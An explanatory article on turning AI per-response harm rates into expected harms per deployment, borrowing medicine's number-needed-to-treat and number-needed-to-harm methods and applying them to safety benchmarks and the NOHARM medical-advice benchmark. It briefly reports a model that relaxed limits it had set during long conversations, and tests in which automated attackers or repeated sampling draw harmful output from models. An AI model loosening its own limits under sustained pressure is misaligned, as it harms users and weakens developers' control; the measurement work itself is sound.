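# Translating per-response harm rates into expected harms per deployment for AI systems

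## What does a per-response harm rate tell you, and what does it leave out?

A harm rate is the share of an AI system's tested responses that a human or machine judge labels harmful under a stated definition. Researchers and developers measure it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by sending the model a set of requests and grading its responses. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (sets of test requests with a scoring rule) and found that 166 of them, or 79%, used a pass-or-fail proportion of this kind as their main or only measure.

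Developers often publish the percentage of responses that were harmless rather than the harm rate. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful test requests when tested without product instructions, which is a harm rate of 5.33%. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer website, the harmless share rose to 99.53%, a harm rate of 0.47%. The harm rate was about eleven times higher without those instructions, and only the lower rate describes the product that a member of the public would use.

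Someone deciding whether to release such a product needs to know how many harms to expect in a deployment, meaning the use of a particular system by a specified population for a specified time or volume. They also need to know how that number compares with the harms expected without the system. The harm rate is one input to these estimates, and they need to know exactly what it measures before multiplying it by anything.

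### What the rate counts

The unit of a harm rate is whatever its denominator counts, such as a response, a conversation, a user, or a patient case. Two rates with the same unit can still have different denominators. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of models prompted in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, defines two rates with the same numerator. The "attack success rate" divides harmful responses by all prompts, while the "harmful content rate" divides them only by the prompts that the model did not refuse. If a model receives 1,000 prompts, refuses 800, and gives 2 harmful answers to the other 200, the first rate is 0.2% and the second is 1%. The second rate should be multiplied only by the number of requests the model answers. Multiplying it by all requests would overstate the harm fivefold in this example.

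The definition of harm can matter more than the denominator. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran each of 90 risky prompts 100 times on two small models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, and scaled the results to 100,000 responses. If only responses with harmful content count as failures, Gemma would produce 5,361 and GPT-OSS 1,262. If every failure to refuse also counts, the figures become 19,504 and 1,715. Adding incoherent text leaves Gemma's figure unchanged and raises GPT-OSS's to 7,821. From the same 9,000 responses per model, Gemma's failure rate is therefore about 4, 11 or 2.5 times that of GPT-OSS, depending on the definition.

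### From a rate to a count

If a hypothetical chatbot has a harm rate of 0.2% per response in ordinary use, the same rate can be written as a probability of 0.002, as 2 per 1,000, or as 1 in 500. People react differently to these formats. In an experiment reported in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), participants perceived a risk as highest when it was written as "1 in X", rating it about 30 percentage points higher than the same risk written as a percentage. "X in 1,000" raised the rating by 13 points. PIF, which advises producers of health information, recommends giving any two risks over the same denominator, such as 2 per 1,000 and 1 per 1,000, because a reader comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 1,000 has to remember that the bigger number is the smaller risk.

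The expected count is the average number of harms over a deployment. If the rate is constant, the expected count is the rate times the number of responses, so a million responses at 0.2% give 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 expected harmful responses. More generally, it is the sum of the probabilities of harm over all responses, so the chatbot's risk can vary between requests as long as it averages 0.2% over the responses in question. Broadwater uses the same formula and says that it assumes independence, but the average is the same whether or not failures are independent. Statements about how far the actual count may stray from the average, or about the chance of seeing no harm at all, do need that assumption.

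The chance of at least one harmful response is often confused with the expected number of harmful responses. If failures are independent and each response has probability p of being harmful, all n responses are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the invented chatbot, with p = 0.002, the chance over 1,000 responses is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%, while the expected count is 2. Over 500 responses the expected count is exactly 1, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, so a rate of 1 in 500 does not mean that every 500 responses will include a harmful one.

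This slip appears even in good technical work, such as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output, and approximates the probability of at least one harmful output, 1 − (1 − p)^n, as np, which is 1. The expected count is 1 a day, but the probability of at least one is again about 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without any. The approximation is accurate while np is small and fails as np approaches 1. For ten responses from the invented chatbot, the exact probability is 1.98% and the approximation gives 2%.

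Whether to use the expected number of harms or the chance of at least one depends on the harm. For common, limited harms in a large deployment, the chance of at least one is nearly useless. Over a million responses, a chatbot with a 0.2% harm rate would produce about 2,000 harmful responses and one with a 0.02% rate about 200, but the chance of at least one is practically 100% for both. For a harm so grave that a single occurrence would be unacceptable, a decision-maker needs the chance of at least one.

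Some published test scores measure whether a model fails at least once in several attempts, so multiplying them by the number of responses does not give the expected number of harmful responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, includes a test in which an automated attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it stays safe in all of them. On such a test, a model that failed independently in 0.2% of attempts would score 99.8% with one attempt and 82% with a hundred. Angell and colleagues show how much the number of attempts can change a result. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B. When they took one response per request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced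 at least one. A request counts toward the 74% even if only one of its 10,000 responses was harmful, so 74% is not the share of responses that were harmful.

### When failures come together

The share of conversations that contain a harmful response depends on how failures are distributed as well as on the per-response rate. Suppose each conversation with the invented chatbot contains 20 responses, so that a million responses make 50,000 conversations. With a per-response rate of 0.2% and independent failures, the chance that a conversation contains at least one failure is 1 − 0.998^20, or about 3.9%. If the chatbot instead answers harmfully all 20 times in a few conversations and never in the rest, the per-response rate is still 0.2%, but only 0.2% of conversations are affected.

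| One million responses at a 0.2% harm rate, 20 per conversation | Independent failures | Failures all in the same conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful responses | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Conversations with at least one | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Expected number of such conversations | about 1,960 | 100 |
| Harmful responses in each, on average | about 1 | 20 |
| Range of the total count, 95 times in 100 | about 1,910 to 2,090 | about 1,610 to 2,390 |

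The two deployments have the same harm rate and the same expected count, but their operators would need to respond differently. In one, nearly 2,000 conversations each contain a single bad answer, while in the other, a hundred people get only bad answers. The total is also much less predictable in the second case, because it rises or falls by 20 at a time. An evaluator who doesn't know how failures cluster can still bound the share of conversations affected. It is at least 0.2% and at most 20 × 0.2% = 4%, which would require that no conversation contain more than one failure.

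Real systems probably lie between the two columns. A person who wants something harmful will ask for it repeatedly, and once a model has complied, its earlier answer is part of the context for its next one. Anthropic's reviewers noticed something similar in Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.1), which in long conversations sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

The same tests show why a rate per conversation has to come from testing conversations. On single requests about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk, the model without product instructions gave a harmless response 99.30% of the time. In tests of whole conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60%, plus or minus 14 points. If each response failed independently 0.7% of the time, a conversation would need about 73 responses to have a 40% chance of at least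 one failure. But the comparison is loose, because in the conversation tests another AI model also played a user with a written persona, objectives and tactics, and the graders applied a rubric made for that risk area. The gap between 0.7% and 40% therefore comes partly from the change of unit, partly from a harder test and partly from a different standard, and the published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

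### Halving a small number

Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot ships a new version that lowers the harm rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. The relative change is a 50% cut. The absolute risk, meaning the probability of harm per response, falls from 2 per 1,000 to 1 per 1,000, so the risk difference is 1 fewer harmful response per 1,000. A model that went from 20% to 10% would also have cut its rate by 50%, but its risk difference would be 100 fewer per 1,000. In medicine, one divided by the reduction in absolute risk is called the number needed to treat, which here is 1,000 responses for each harmful one avoided. When the risk rises instead, one divided by the increase is called the number needed to harm.

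Research on health communication suggests that how a risk is expressed changes what people believe about it. *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review of 35 studies, gives the example of a drug that lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%. A writer could call this a 50% reduction or a reduction of 5 percentage points. Across the studies, people thought a reduction was larger, and found it more persuasive, when it was given in relative terms, like the 50% figure. Health professionals did no better than the public. None of the studies measured what people did afterward, so the effect on real decisions is less certain.

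Readers given only a relative risk can badly misjudge the absolute risks behind it. In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) had the BBC News website show visitors one of two versions of a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version said the risk was 50% lower, and the other gave the risks as 19 in 100 and 9 in 100. Readers of the first version had to guess the underlying risks, and their median error was 11 points on the higher risk and 6 on the lower. Readers of the second only had to remember the numbers, and their median error was zero. That made the comparison uneven, but anyone told that a new model "halves" harmful responses also has to guess the starting rate.

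Absolute figures can also mislead when given without a volume. One fewer harmful response per 1,000 can seem small, but over a million responses it means 1,000 fewer. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends stating the group and the time interval along with the chance, as in "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes" rather than "the chance is 10%". For the invented chatbot, the equivalent would be "2 in every 1,000 responses, at a million responses a month".

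### What the product leaves out

Multiplying the rate by the volume gives 2,000 harmful responses, but this estimate is correct only if the rate applies to the requests people really make. Test requests usually come from other sources. OpenAI built its main safety tests for GPT-6 Astra around cases that its earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Multiplying those rates by all of ChatGPT's use would be a mistake. The calculation needs both the prevalence of each kind of request (its share of real use) and the harm rate within it.

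A per-response harm rate also leaves out what people do with the answer, so a response judged harmful in a test may not harm anyone. Anthropic grades strictly on purpose. Its graders flagged many responses about illegal drugs that discouraged use, because they also contained procedural detail. In one, the model declined to give an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Such an answer might lead some readers to harm and help others avoid it. Grading can also miss harm, since advice that looks sound in general can be bad for the person who asked. To account for this, *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has evaluators rate the likelihood of harm to a particular user on a seven-point scale. Advice to take on major debt gets the top score when the user has no income. Yu and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 of US teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about self-injury each month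 receive inadequate responses. They present this figure as possible exposure, not as a count of teenagers harmed.

A count also doesn't measure how severe the harms are. Two thousand insulting jokes and two thousand usable instructions for poisoning someone give the same total. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review distinguished levels of severity.

Finally, the total number of harms doesn't show how many the AI system adds or prevents. That depends on the comparator, meaning what people would have used, or what would have happened, in its place. Over the same million questions, the invented chatbot gives 1,000 fewer harmful answers than a source that answers harmfully 3 times in 1,000, but 1,000 more than a source that does so once in 1,000.

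## How does medicine calculate and report the number needed to harm?

In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment arm or a control arm and compare the bad outcomes in each. For a long time they usually summarised the comparison as a ratio, such as "40% fewer strokes", which leaves out how common strokes were without the treatment. In *An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment*, Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts (1988) proposed an alternative, the number needed to treat (NNT), which is the average number of patients treated for each bad outcome avoided.

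Cook and Sackett (1995) explained in *The number needed to treat* that doctors needed this measure because even a large percentage reduction in a small risk may bring too little benefit to justify a drug's cost and side effects. They also thought that a number of patients would be easier to use at the bedside than a difference between two probabilities.

### From two arms to two numbers

Suppose a trial gives 1,000 cancer patients a new drug and 1,000 others standard care, and follows everyone for five years. The rates in this hypothetical trial come from the worked examples in *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH in early breast cancer* (Buonaiuto, Mangiacotti and colleagues, 2026).

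| | Cancer returned | Cancer did not return | Serious side effect | No serious side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 150 | 850 | 80 | 920 |
| Standard care | 200 | 800 | 40 | 960 |

The two columns on cancer form one two-by-two table, and the two on side effects form another. Write p_T for the risk of an outcome in the treatment arm and p_C for the risk in the control arm. For cancer returning, the absolute risk reduction is p_C − p_T = 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, so the NNT is 1/0.05 = 20. The risk of side effects was higher with treatment, so we subtract in the opposite order to get p_T − p_C = 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04, and the number needed to harm (NNH) is 1/0.04 = 25. A good drug has a low NNT and a high NNH.

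The NNH is based only on the harm the drug adds. Of every 1,000 treated patients, 80 had a serious side effect, but so did 40 of every 1,000 on standard care. The drug therefore accounts for 40 extra cases per 1,000 patients, which gives an NNH of 25. It is easy to look only at the treated patients and get 12.5 by mistake. For this reason, some statisticians prefer the longer name "number needed to treat for an additional harmful outcome".

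This drug's NNT is below its NNH: per 1,000 patients, it prevents 50 recurrences and adds 40 serious side effects. Whether it is worth taking still depends on how bad a recurrence is compared with a side effect. Real trials produce several NNTs and NNHs. The KATHERINE trial compared the breast cancer drug T-DM1 with an older drug, trastuzumab. From its five-year results, Buonaiuto and colleagues calculated an NNT of 8 for preventing either death or the return of invasive cancer, and 27 for preventing death alone. The NNH was 10 for a severe side effect and 6 for having to stop treatment.

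### What has to come with the number

A number needed to treat (NNT) can't be interpreted without knowing its outcome, comparator, patients and duration. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, object to the usual shorthand, "50 patients need to be treated to prevent one adverse outcome". Their fuller version compares two groups of 50 patients, both at about the same risk as the people in the study. One group gets the treatment for as long as the study lasted, and the other gets what the control arm got. On average, the treated group has one fewer adverse outcome.

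People can easily forget the comparator when they repeat an NNH. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025) describes a trial that compared two kinds of drug that reduce stomach acid. Of 13,415 patients in the proton pump inhibitor group, 18.3% died in hospital within 90 days, against 17.5% of 13,356 in the group assigned histamine-2 blockers. The trial estimated the difference at 0.93 percentage points, which would make the NNH about 108, although the confidence interval just included zero. Even if the difference is real, it applies only to the choice between these two drugs, and another trial would be needed to compare a proton pump inhibitor with no drug.

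### The same ratio at different baseline risks

The baseline risk is the risk without the treatment, which researchers estimate from a trial's control arm. Cook and Sackett used trials of blood-pressure drugs to show how much it affects the NNT. The drugs lowered the five-year risk of stroke from 20% to 12% among patients with moderately high blood pressure, and from 1.5% to 0.9% among those with mildly high blood pressure. Both are reductions of 40%, but the NNT is 1/0.08, or about 13, for the first group and 1/0.006, or about 167, for the second.

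When the relative risk reduction is constant, the NNT is 1/(baseline risk × relative risk reduction), so a doctor can adjust a published NNT for a particular patient. If the patient's baseline risk is f times that of the trial's patients, the patient's NNT is the published one divided by f. The moderate group's NNT is 12.5, so someone with half that group's stroke risk has an NNT of 12.5/0.5 = 25. The relative risk reduction isn't always constant, and the doctor's estimate of f is partly a judgment, so Cook and Sackett suggest trying several values.

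A drug may benefit lower-risk patients less without harming them less. Suppose a blood-pressure drug caused a serious side effect in 1 patient in 100 over the five years, whatever the patient's risk of stroke. Treating 1,000 moderate cases would prevent 80 strokes and cause 10 side effects, while treating 1,000 mild cases would prevent only 6 strokes and cause the same number of side effects. The NNH is 100 in both groups, but someone who knew only that the drug "cuts strokes by 40%" could not tell that side effects would outnumber prevented strokes in the mild cases.

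### EMPA-REG OUTCOME and the time horizon

The simple subtraction works when a trial follows every patient for the same time. In many trials, people join at different dates and some drop out, so the calculation has to allow for how long each person was followed. One such trial, EMPA-REG OUTCOME, compared the diabetes drug empagliflozin with placebo. Its main outcome was cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack or non-fatal stroke, and 12.1% of the placebo group had one of these. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two groups, was 0.86.

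Ludwig, Darmon and Guerci (2020), in *Computing and interpreting the Number Needed to Treat for Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials*, turned these figures into an NNT. Let S be the probability that a placebo patient reaches a given time without an event. If the hazard ratio is constant, the same probability for a treated patient is S raised to the power of the hazard ratio. The difference between them is the absolute risk reduction:

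NNT = 1/(0.879^0.86 − 0.879) = 1/0.016, or 63 after rounding up.

This NNT applies to 3.1 years, the trial's median observation time, and has a wide 95% confidence interval (34 to 882). It is also slightly approximate, because 12.1% is the share of placebo patients who had an event at any point in the trial, while the formula uses the risk at 3.1 years. If events occurred steadily at the trial's placebo rate of 4.4 per 100 patients per year, that risk would be nearly 13% and the NNT about 60.

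Ludwig and colleagues advise against converting 63 patients over 3.1 years into about 195 patients over one year, because the NNT does not change linearly with time. A drug that began to prevent heart attacks only after two years would have no finite NNT at one year, whatever its NNT at three years. Longer follow-up usually lowers the NNT because more events have had time to happen. In NATALEE, another of the breast cancer trials that Buonaiuto and colleagues examined, the NNT fell from 36 at three years to 22 at five. In ExteNET it rose from 16 to 20, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that this may be chance.

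Differences in baseline risk and trial duration make it hard to rank drugs by their number needed to treat (NNT). In a trial of albiglutide, 5.9 per 100 placebo patients had a cardiovascular event each year, and the NNT was 53 after 1.6 years. In a trial of dulaglutide, the yearly placebo rate was 2.7 per 100, and the NNT was 67 after more than five years. Ludwig and colleagues say that ranking the two drugs on these numbers would be highly inappropriate.

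Researchers often get the calculation wrong. *Calculation of NNTs in RCTs with time-to-event outcomes* (Hildebrandt, Vervölgyi and Bender, 2009) reviewed 734 randomised trials from four leading medical journals. Only 62 reported an NNT. Of those, 34 measured the time until an event, and half of the 34 used an unsuitable method. One divided the number of events by the number of patients in each group (32 of 686 on placebo and 15 of 682 on treatment), which gave an NNT of 40 over 3.3 years. But 3.3 years was only the average follow-up. Hildebrandt and colleagues read the risks at 3.3 years from the trial's own curves, which showed 4.1% on placebo and 2.35% on treatment, and calculated an NNT of 57.

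### Who benefits when the NNT is 63?

People often take an NNT of 63 to mean that one patient benefits and the other 62 take the drug for nothing. Even admirers of the measure read it this way. *In praise of the NNT*, an Incidental Economist blog post about the blood-pressure figures, says that one in 167 patients with mild hypertension benefits from treatment.

The trial results don't support that reading. Of 63 patients like those in EMPA-REG OUTCOME, about 7.6 would have an event within 3.1 years on placebo and about 6.6 on empagliflozin. The average difference is one event, but the trial cannot show how the benefit is spread among the patients. The drug might fully protect one person in 63 and do nothing for anyone else, or it might lower everybody's risk from 12.1% to 10.5%, so that all 63 gain a little, as Ludwig and colleagues suggest. It might also delay heart attacks in many people,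 moving a few of them past the end of the 3.1 years. All of these would produce the same NNT.

Some patients might even be worse off. Suppose empagliflozin prevented an event in 3% of patients and caused one in 1.4% who would not otherwise have had one. The risk would still fall by 1.6 percentage points and the NNT would still be 63, but the drug would help one patient for every 33 treated and harm one for every 71. The NNT equals the number treated per patient helped only if the treatment never causes the outcome it is meant to prevent, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity.

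Without the assumption, a trial gives only a range for the share of patients saved. The share must be at least p_C − p_T, since anyone the drug harms has to be offset by someone else it saves. It can't be more than p_C, because the drug can only save people who would have had an event without it, or more than 1 − p_T, because everyone it saves ends up without one. For EMPA-REG OUTCOME the share is between 1.6% and 12.1%, so the number treated per patient saved is between about 8 and 63. Researchers can sometimes narrow the range by adding data on people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug.

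An NNH of 25 likewise means a net increase of one harm for every 25 people exposed, and the number of individuals harmed may be higher if the exposure also protects others. Forecasting the total doesn't require knowing who was harmed or protected. If 63,000 similar patients took empagliflozin for 3.1 years, the best estimate would be 1,000 fewer events.

### From one patient to a population

Public health researchers make forecasts of this kind with population impact measures, which convert a risk difference into a number of cases in a particular population over a particular time. For a treatment, the measure is the "number of events prevented in a population":

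events prevented = N × P_d × P_e × r × RRR

Here N is the size of the population, P_d is the share with the condition, and P_e is the share of people with the condition whom a new policy would bring into treatment. The last two terms, the baseline risk r and the relative risk reduction RRR, multiply to give the absolute risk reduction.

In an invented town of 100,000 adults, 10% have moderately high blood pressure. Doctors already treat 30% of this group, and a new policy could raise that to 80%, but only four in five of the new patients would take their pills. P_e is therefore (0.80 − 0.30) × 0.80 = 0.40, and the policy adds 100,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 4,000 treated people. With Cook and Sackett's figures, it would prevent 4,000 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 320 strokes over five years. Dividing 4,000 by the NNT of 12.5 gives the same answer. If the 4,000 had mildly high blood pressure instead, the policy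 would prevent 24 strokes.

A second measure, the "population impact number of eliminating a risk factor", is the number of cases that would not occur over a stated period if nobody were exposed to a harmful factor. It equals the size of the population times its overall risk times the fraction of that risk due to the exposure. If a share e of people are exposed and exposure multiplies their risk by RR, this fraction is e(RR − 1)/(1 + e(RR − 1)).

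Suppose that 20% of the town's adults smoke, that smoking doubles the risk of a heart attack, and that 2% of all the adults will have one in the next five years. The fraction is 0.2/1.2, or one-sixth, so smoking accounts for about 333 of the 2,000 expected heart attacks. Non-smokers have a risk of 1.67% and smokers 3.33%, so the NNH is 60. Dividing the 20,000 smokers by 60 also gives about 333.

These calculations need local data that trials don't provide, such as how many people have the condition and how many of them take their pills. They also assume that the exposure causes the extra cases. If smokers in the town also ate worse than non-smokers, some of the 333 heart attacks would happen even if everyone stopped smoking.

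### What readers make of the formats

The Cochrane review that found relative reductions more persuasive than absolute ones also found that people understood both better than NNTs. The review reports standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Readers understood absolute reductions better than NNTs by 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average reader of an absolute reduction ahead of about two-thirds of the people given an NNT. Readers understood relative reductions better than NNTs by 0.73. There was practically no difference in understanding between relative and absolute reductions (0.02).

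The same effect also looked smaller, by 0.79, as an NNT than as an absolute reduction, but the two formats were about equally persuasive. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality, partly because the studies disagreed. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* reports that patients understand NNTs poorly but that the format may make a treatment seem more effective. Many people therefore struggle with NNTs, but it isn't clear which way the format biases them. According to Root and Smeeth, studies have not shown that doctors understand an NNT any better than an absolute risk reduction.

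The choice between relative and absolute figures can change what people say they would do. Farmer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms, and 15% when they read it in absolute terms. In another, 94% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective when they saw its effect on mortality as a relative reduction, compared with 68% when they saw the same effect as a reduction of 2 percentage points. Among patients, the figures were 90% and 67%.

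*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* reports an even larger gap. When general practitioners were asked to imagine being a 55-year-old woman, 68% said they would take medication to halve their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death, but only 18% said they would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both questions describe the same benefit, but the second uses absolute figures and also talks about staying well instead of dying, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

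People who are given the baseline risk don't always use it. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* (2024), dentists read about a gum treatment for patients who had a 4% risk of losing several teeth. The treatment reduced that risk by 25%, which would spare 1 patient in 100. Many of the dentists who saw the relative figure thought it would spare 25 in 100. Those who saw absolute numbers did slightly better, but most dentists in both groups got the benefit wrong.

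An NNH of 500 roughly means "1 in 500 extra", so research on the "1 in X" format is relevant to it too. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) ran seven experiments and found that a probability seemed higher to people when it was written with a numerator of 1, such as 1 in 200, than as an equivalent rate, such as 5 in 1,000. Other researchers later repeated the comparison five times and found no statistically significant difference in three of the five. The large effect in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* may also shrink for rarer events, because the gap between formats already seemed to be narrowing at 0.1%, the smallest risk in that experiment.

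The 1-in-X format is still common. *Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using "1-in-X" ratios* (Sirota, Juanchich et al., 2018) found that it made up 45.7% of the numerical expressions of medical probability or frequency on the website of Britain's National Health Service. Using "per 1,000" instead makes risks easier to compare and avoids the exaggeration that 1-in-X ratios may cause.

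Farmer and colleagues found no sign that absolute figures bored or confused the 1,093 BBC readers in their experiment. Readers rated the two versions of the story equally interesting and equally easy to understand. The sample was well educated, though, with four in five holding a degree.

### What trial reports are supposed to contain

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a guideline that dates from 1996 and now has 30 items. For any outcome that either happens or doesn't, *CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist of detailed information to include* (Hopewell, Chan and Collins, 2025) calls for the number of events and the denominator in each group, and for both an absolute and a relative effect with its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. Trial reports also have to state the comparator and when the outcome was measured. A reader can calculate an NNT or NNH from this information.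 The checklist gives the risk difference as its example of an absolute effect and does not require an NNT, which CONSORT's 2001 explanatory document had described as potentially helpful.

The CONSORT guideline for reporting randomised trials has a separate item for harms. Authors should report harms for each group, preferably in a table with the number of participants at risk. Hopewell and colleagues recommend giving the number of participants with at least one harm and, where appropriate, the number of harmful events, since one patient can have several. If there were no adverse events, authors should state this.

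Trials should report both relative and absolute effects because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Relative effects tend to change less when the baseline risk changes, so a doctor can apply them to a different group of patients from the one in the trial. But for rare outcomes, a relative effect reported alone makes the treatment look more important than it is.

Many researchers don't follow this advice. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios and risk differences in parallel cluster randomised trials* (2026), past reviews found that only 8% to 20% of trial reports gave both relative and absolute effects. Systematic reviews, which pool the results of many trials, often omit absolute effects or report them incorrectly. *Exploring the characteristics, methods and reporting of systematic reviews with meta-analyses of time-to-event outcomes*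 (2024) examined 100 systematic reviews, half of them published by Cochrane. Absolute effects appeared in 40 of the 50 Cochrane reviews and 4 of the other 50, and only 22 of the 100 reviews had calculated and reported them correctly.

### Is the NNT worth keeping?

Ivar Sønbø Kristiansen, a critic of the number needed to treat (NNT), has asked whether it is a "number needed to cheat". One mathematical problem is that when both trial arms have the same risk, the NNT is one divided by zero, so a tiny change in risk around that point can turn a huge number needed to treat into a huge number needed to harm. NNTs also can't be averaged. Cook and Sackett's two groups have NNTs of 12.5 and 167, which average about 90, but in a population made up equally of the two, the average risk reduction is 4.3 percentage points and the true NNT is 23. Suissa (2015) points out in *The Number Needed to Treat*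 that researchers who pool trials of different lengths often report a single NNT, although each trial's NNT applies to that trial's duration.

Defenders reply that doctors don't use NNTs for statistical calculations. Hildebrandt and colleagues accept the mathematical objections but think they don't matter when the NNT is only used to explain a result to patients. Cook and Sackett valued the NNT because it made trial results quicker to apply to individual patients. Doctors on ward rounds had found the arithmetic slow and sometimes got it wrong, and dividing a published NNT by f was faster. Buonaiuto and colleagues also find it useful to have benefits and harms in the same form, provided that readers interpret them cautiously.

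A risk difference can do what the NNT does, which weakens this defence. Root and Smeeth note that "five fewer adverse outcomes per 100 people treated" also describes people instead of probabilities, and prompts the reader to ask "five fewer than what?" Since readers interpret NNTs so poorly, this format seems the better default, with the risk in each group alongside. Risk differences are also easier to compute with, because they can be averaged across groups of known size and multiplied by the number of people exposed, and a difference of zero causes no trouble. An NNT or NNH can then be calculated for anyone who finds it helpful.

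## Harmful compared with what?

Safety tests usually measure only the risk with the AI system, so calculating a number needed to harm (NNH) also requires choosing a comparator and finding its risk.

The choice matters a lot for NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used it in *First, do NOHARM* to measure how often language models recommend something that could seriously harm a patient. They published the results as "numbers needed to harm" in December 2025 and as plain rates in 2026.

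### What NOHARM counts as harm

The cases come from written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Wu and colleagues selected 100 of 16,399 consultations, ten from each of ten specialties such as cardiology and dermatology. To list what a doctor might plausibly do in each case, they asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations and merged the duplicates. This left 4,249 options, each a specific action such as ordering a certain blood test or starting a drug at a given dose.

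Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated every option on whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how severe the harm could be. A system can harm a patient by commission, when it recommends something dangerous, or by omission, when it fails to recommend something the patient needs. For a simple urinary tract infection, prescribing opioids would be an error of commission and leaving out antibiotics would be an error of omission.

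Many safety tests treat a refusal as harmless. On NOHARM, a model that refused to answer would do about as badly as a doctor who sent every patient home. In a 2026 version covering 28 models, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, so a test for dangerous recommendations alone would have missed most of these errors.

The harm rate is the share of cases in which the system's plan contains at least one severe error of either kind. In the December 2025 version, an error counted as severe only if all three raters said so.

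### An "NNH" with nothing subtracted

The December 2025 version gave an "NNH" of 11.5 for the best model and 4.5 for the worst. Wu and colleagues also scored a plan that offered every patient only reassurance, and its "NNH" was 3.5. Their methods section defines the measure as the "reciprocal of the case harm rate". The three figures are therefore 1/0.087, 1/0.222 and 1/0.286, and none is calculated against a comparator.

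If patients would otherwise have received nothing, the best model lowers their risk of a severe error from 28.6% to 8.7%, which is an NNT of 1/0.199, or about 5. The worst model lowers it to 22.2%, for an NNT of about 16. A doctor who read the best model's figure of 11.5 as a clinical NNH would instead think that using it endangers one extra patient in every 11 or 12. The figure of 3.5 for recommending nothing makes even less sense as an NNH, since doing nothing adds no risk compared with itself.

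The reciprocal of a harm rate is a true NNH only if the comparator never causes the harm. On NOHARM, a plan that followed the raters' judgment on every option would make no severe errors, so 11.5 and 4.5 would be correct NNHs compared with that plan. But a hospital has no way of choosing a perfect plan.

The 2026 version reports potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The best system's rate is therefore about 34 percentage points lower than doing nothing, and the worst system's is about 12 points lower.

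| NOHARM version | Plan | Cases with a severe error | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Best model | 8.7% | 20 fewer per 100, NNT about 5 |
| December 2025 | Worst model | 22.2% | 6 fewer per 100, NNT about 16 |
| December 2025 | Doing nothing | 28.6% | |
| 2026 | Best system | 2.9% | 34 fewer per 100, NNT about 3 |
| 2026 | Worst system | 24.6% | 12 fewer per 100, NNT about 8 |
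| 2026 | Doing nothing | 37% | |

A hospital that chose the worst 2026 system over the best would raise the risk by 21.7 percentage points, an NNH of about 4.6. Compared with doing nothing, the same system has an NNT of 8.

The NNT of the best system fell from 5 to 3 between the two versions, mostly because the comparator changed rather than because the AI improved. The rate for doing nothing rose from 28.6% to 37%. Both versions have 100 cases and 4,249 options, so the rise presumably comes from a change in scoring. Against the new baseline, the old best model's 8.7% would give an NNT of 3.5.

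These figures also count potentially dangerous plans, not injuries. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates describe a selected set of cases and are not clinical event rates. The cases were mostly mild but puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and a doctor usually has to accept a dangerous recommendation before it reaches a patient. An NNT of 3 means one fewer potentially dangerous plan for every three cases like these, though the confidence intervals on the rates make that number less exact than it looks.

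### Doctors as the comparator

Wu and colleagues argue that anyone worried about harm from medical AI should ask "compared with what?" Many patients wait a long time for a specialist, and the scores for doing nothing suggest that waiting can be dangerous. But a doctor with a puzzling case rarely does nothing, so comparing the AI systems with doctors would be more useful.

The published scores don't provide an NNH against doctors. In the December 2025 version, ten internists wrote plans for 30 of the cases, using their usual references but no AI. Wu and colleagues concluded that some models may already produce safer plans than generalist doctors. But the "safety" score in that version combines mild, moderate and severe errors, with a cap for each case, so it doesn't give the share of plans with a severe error.

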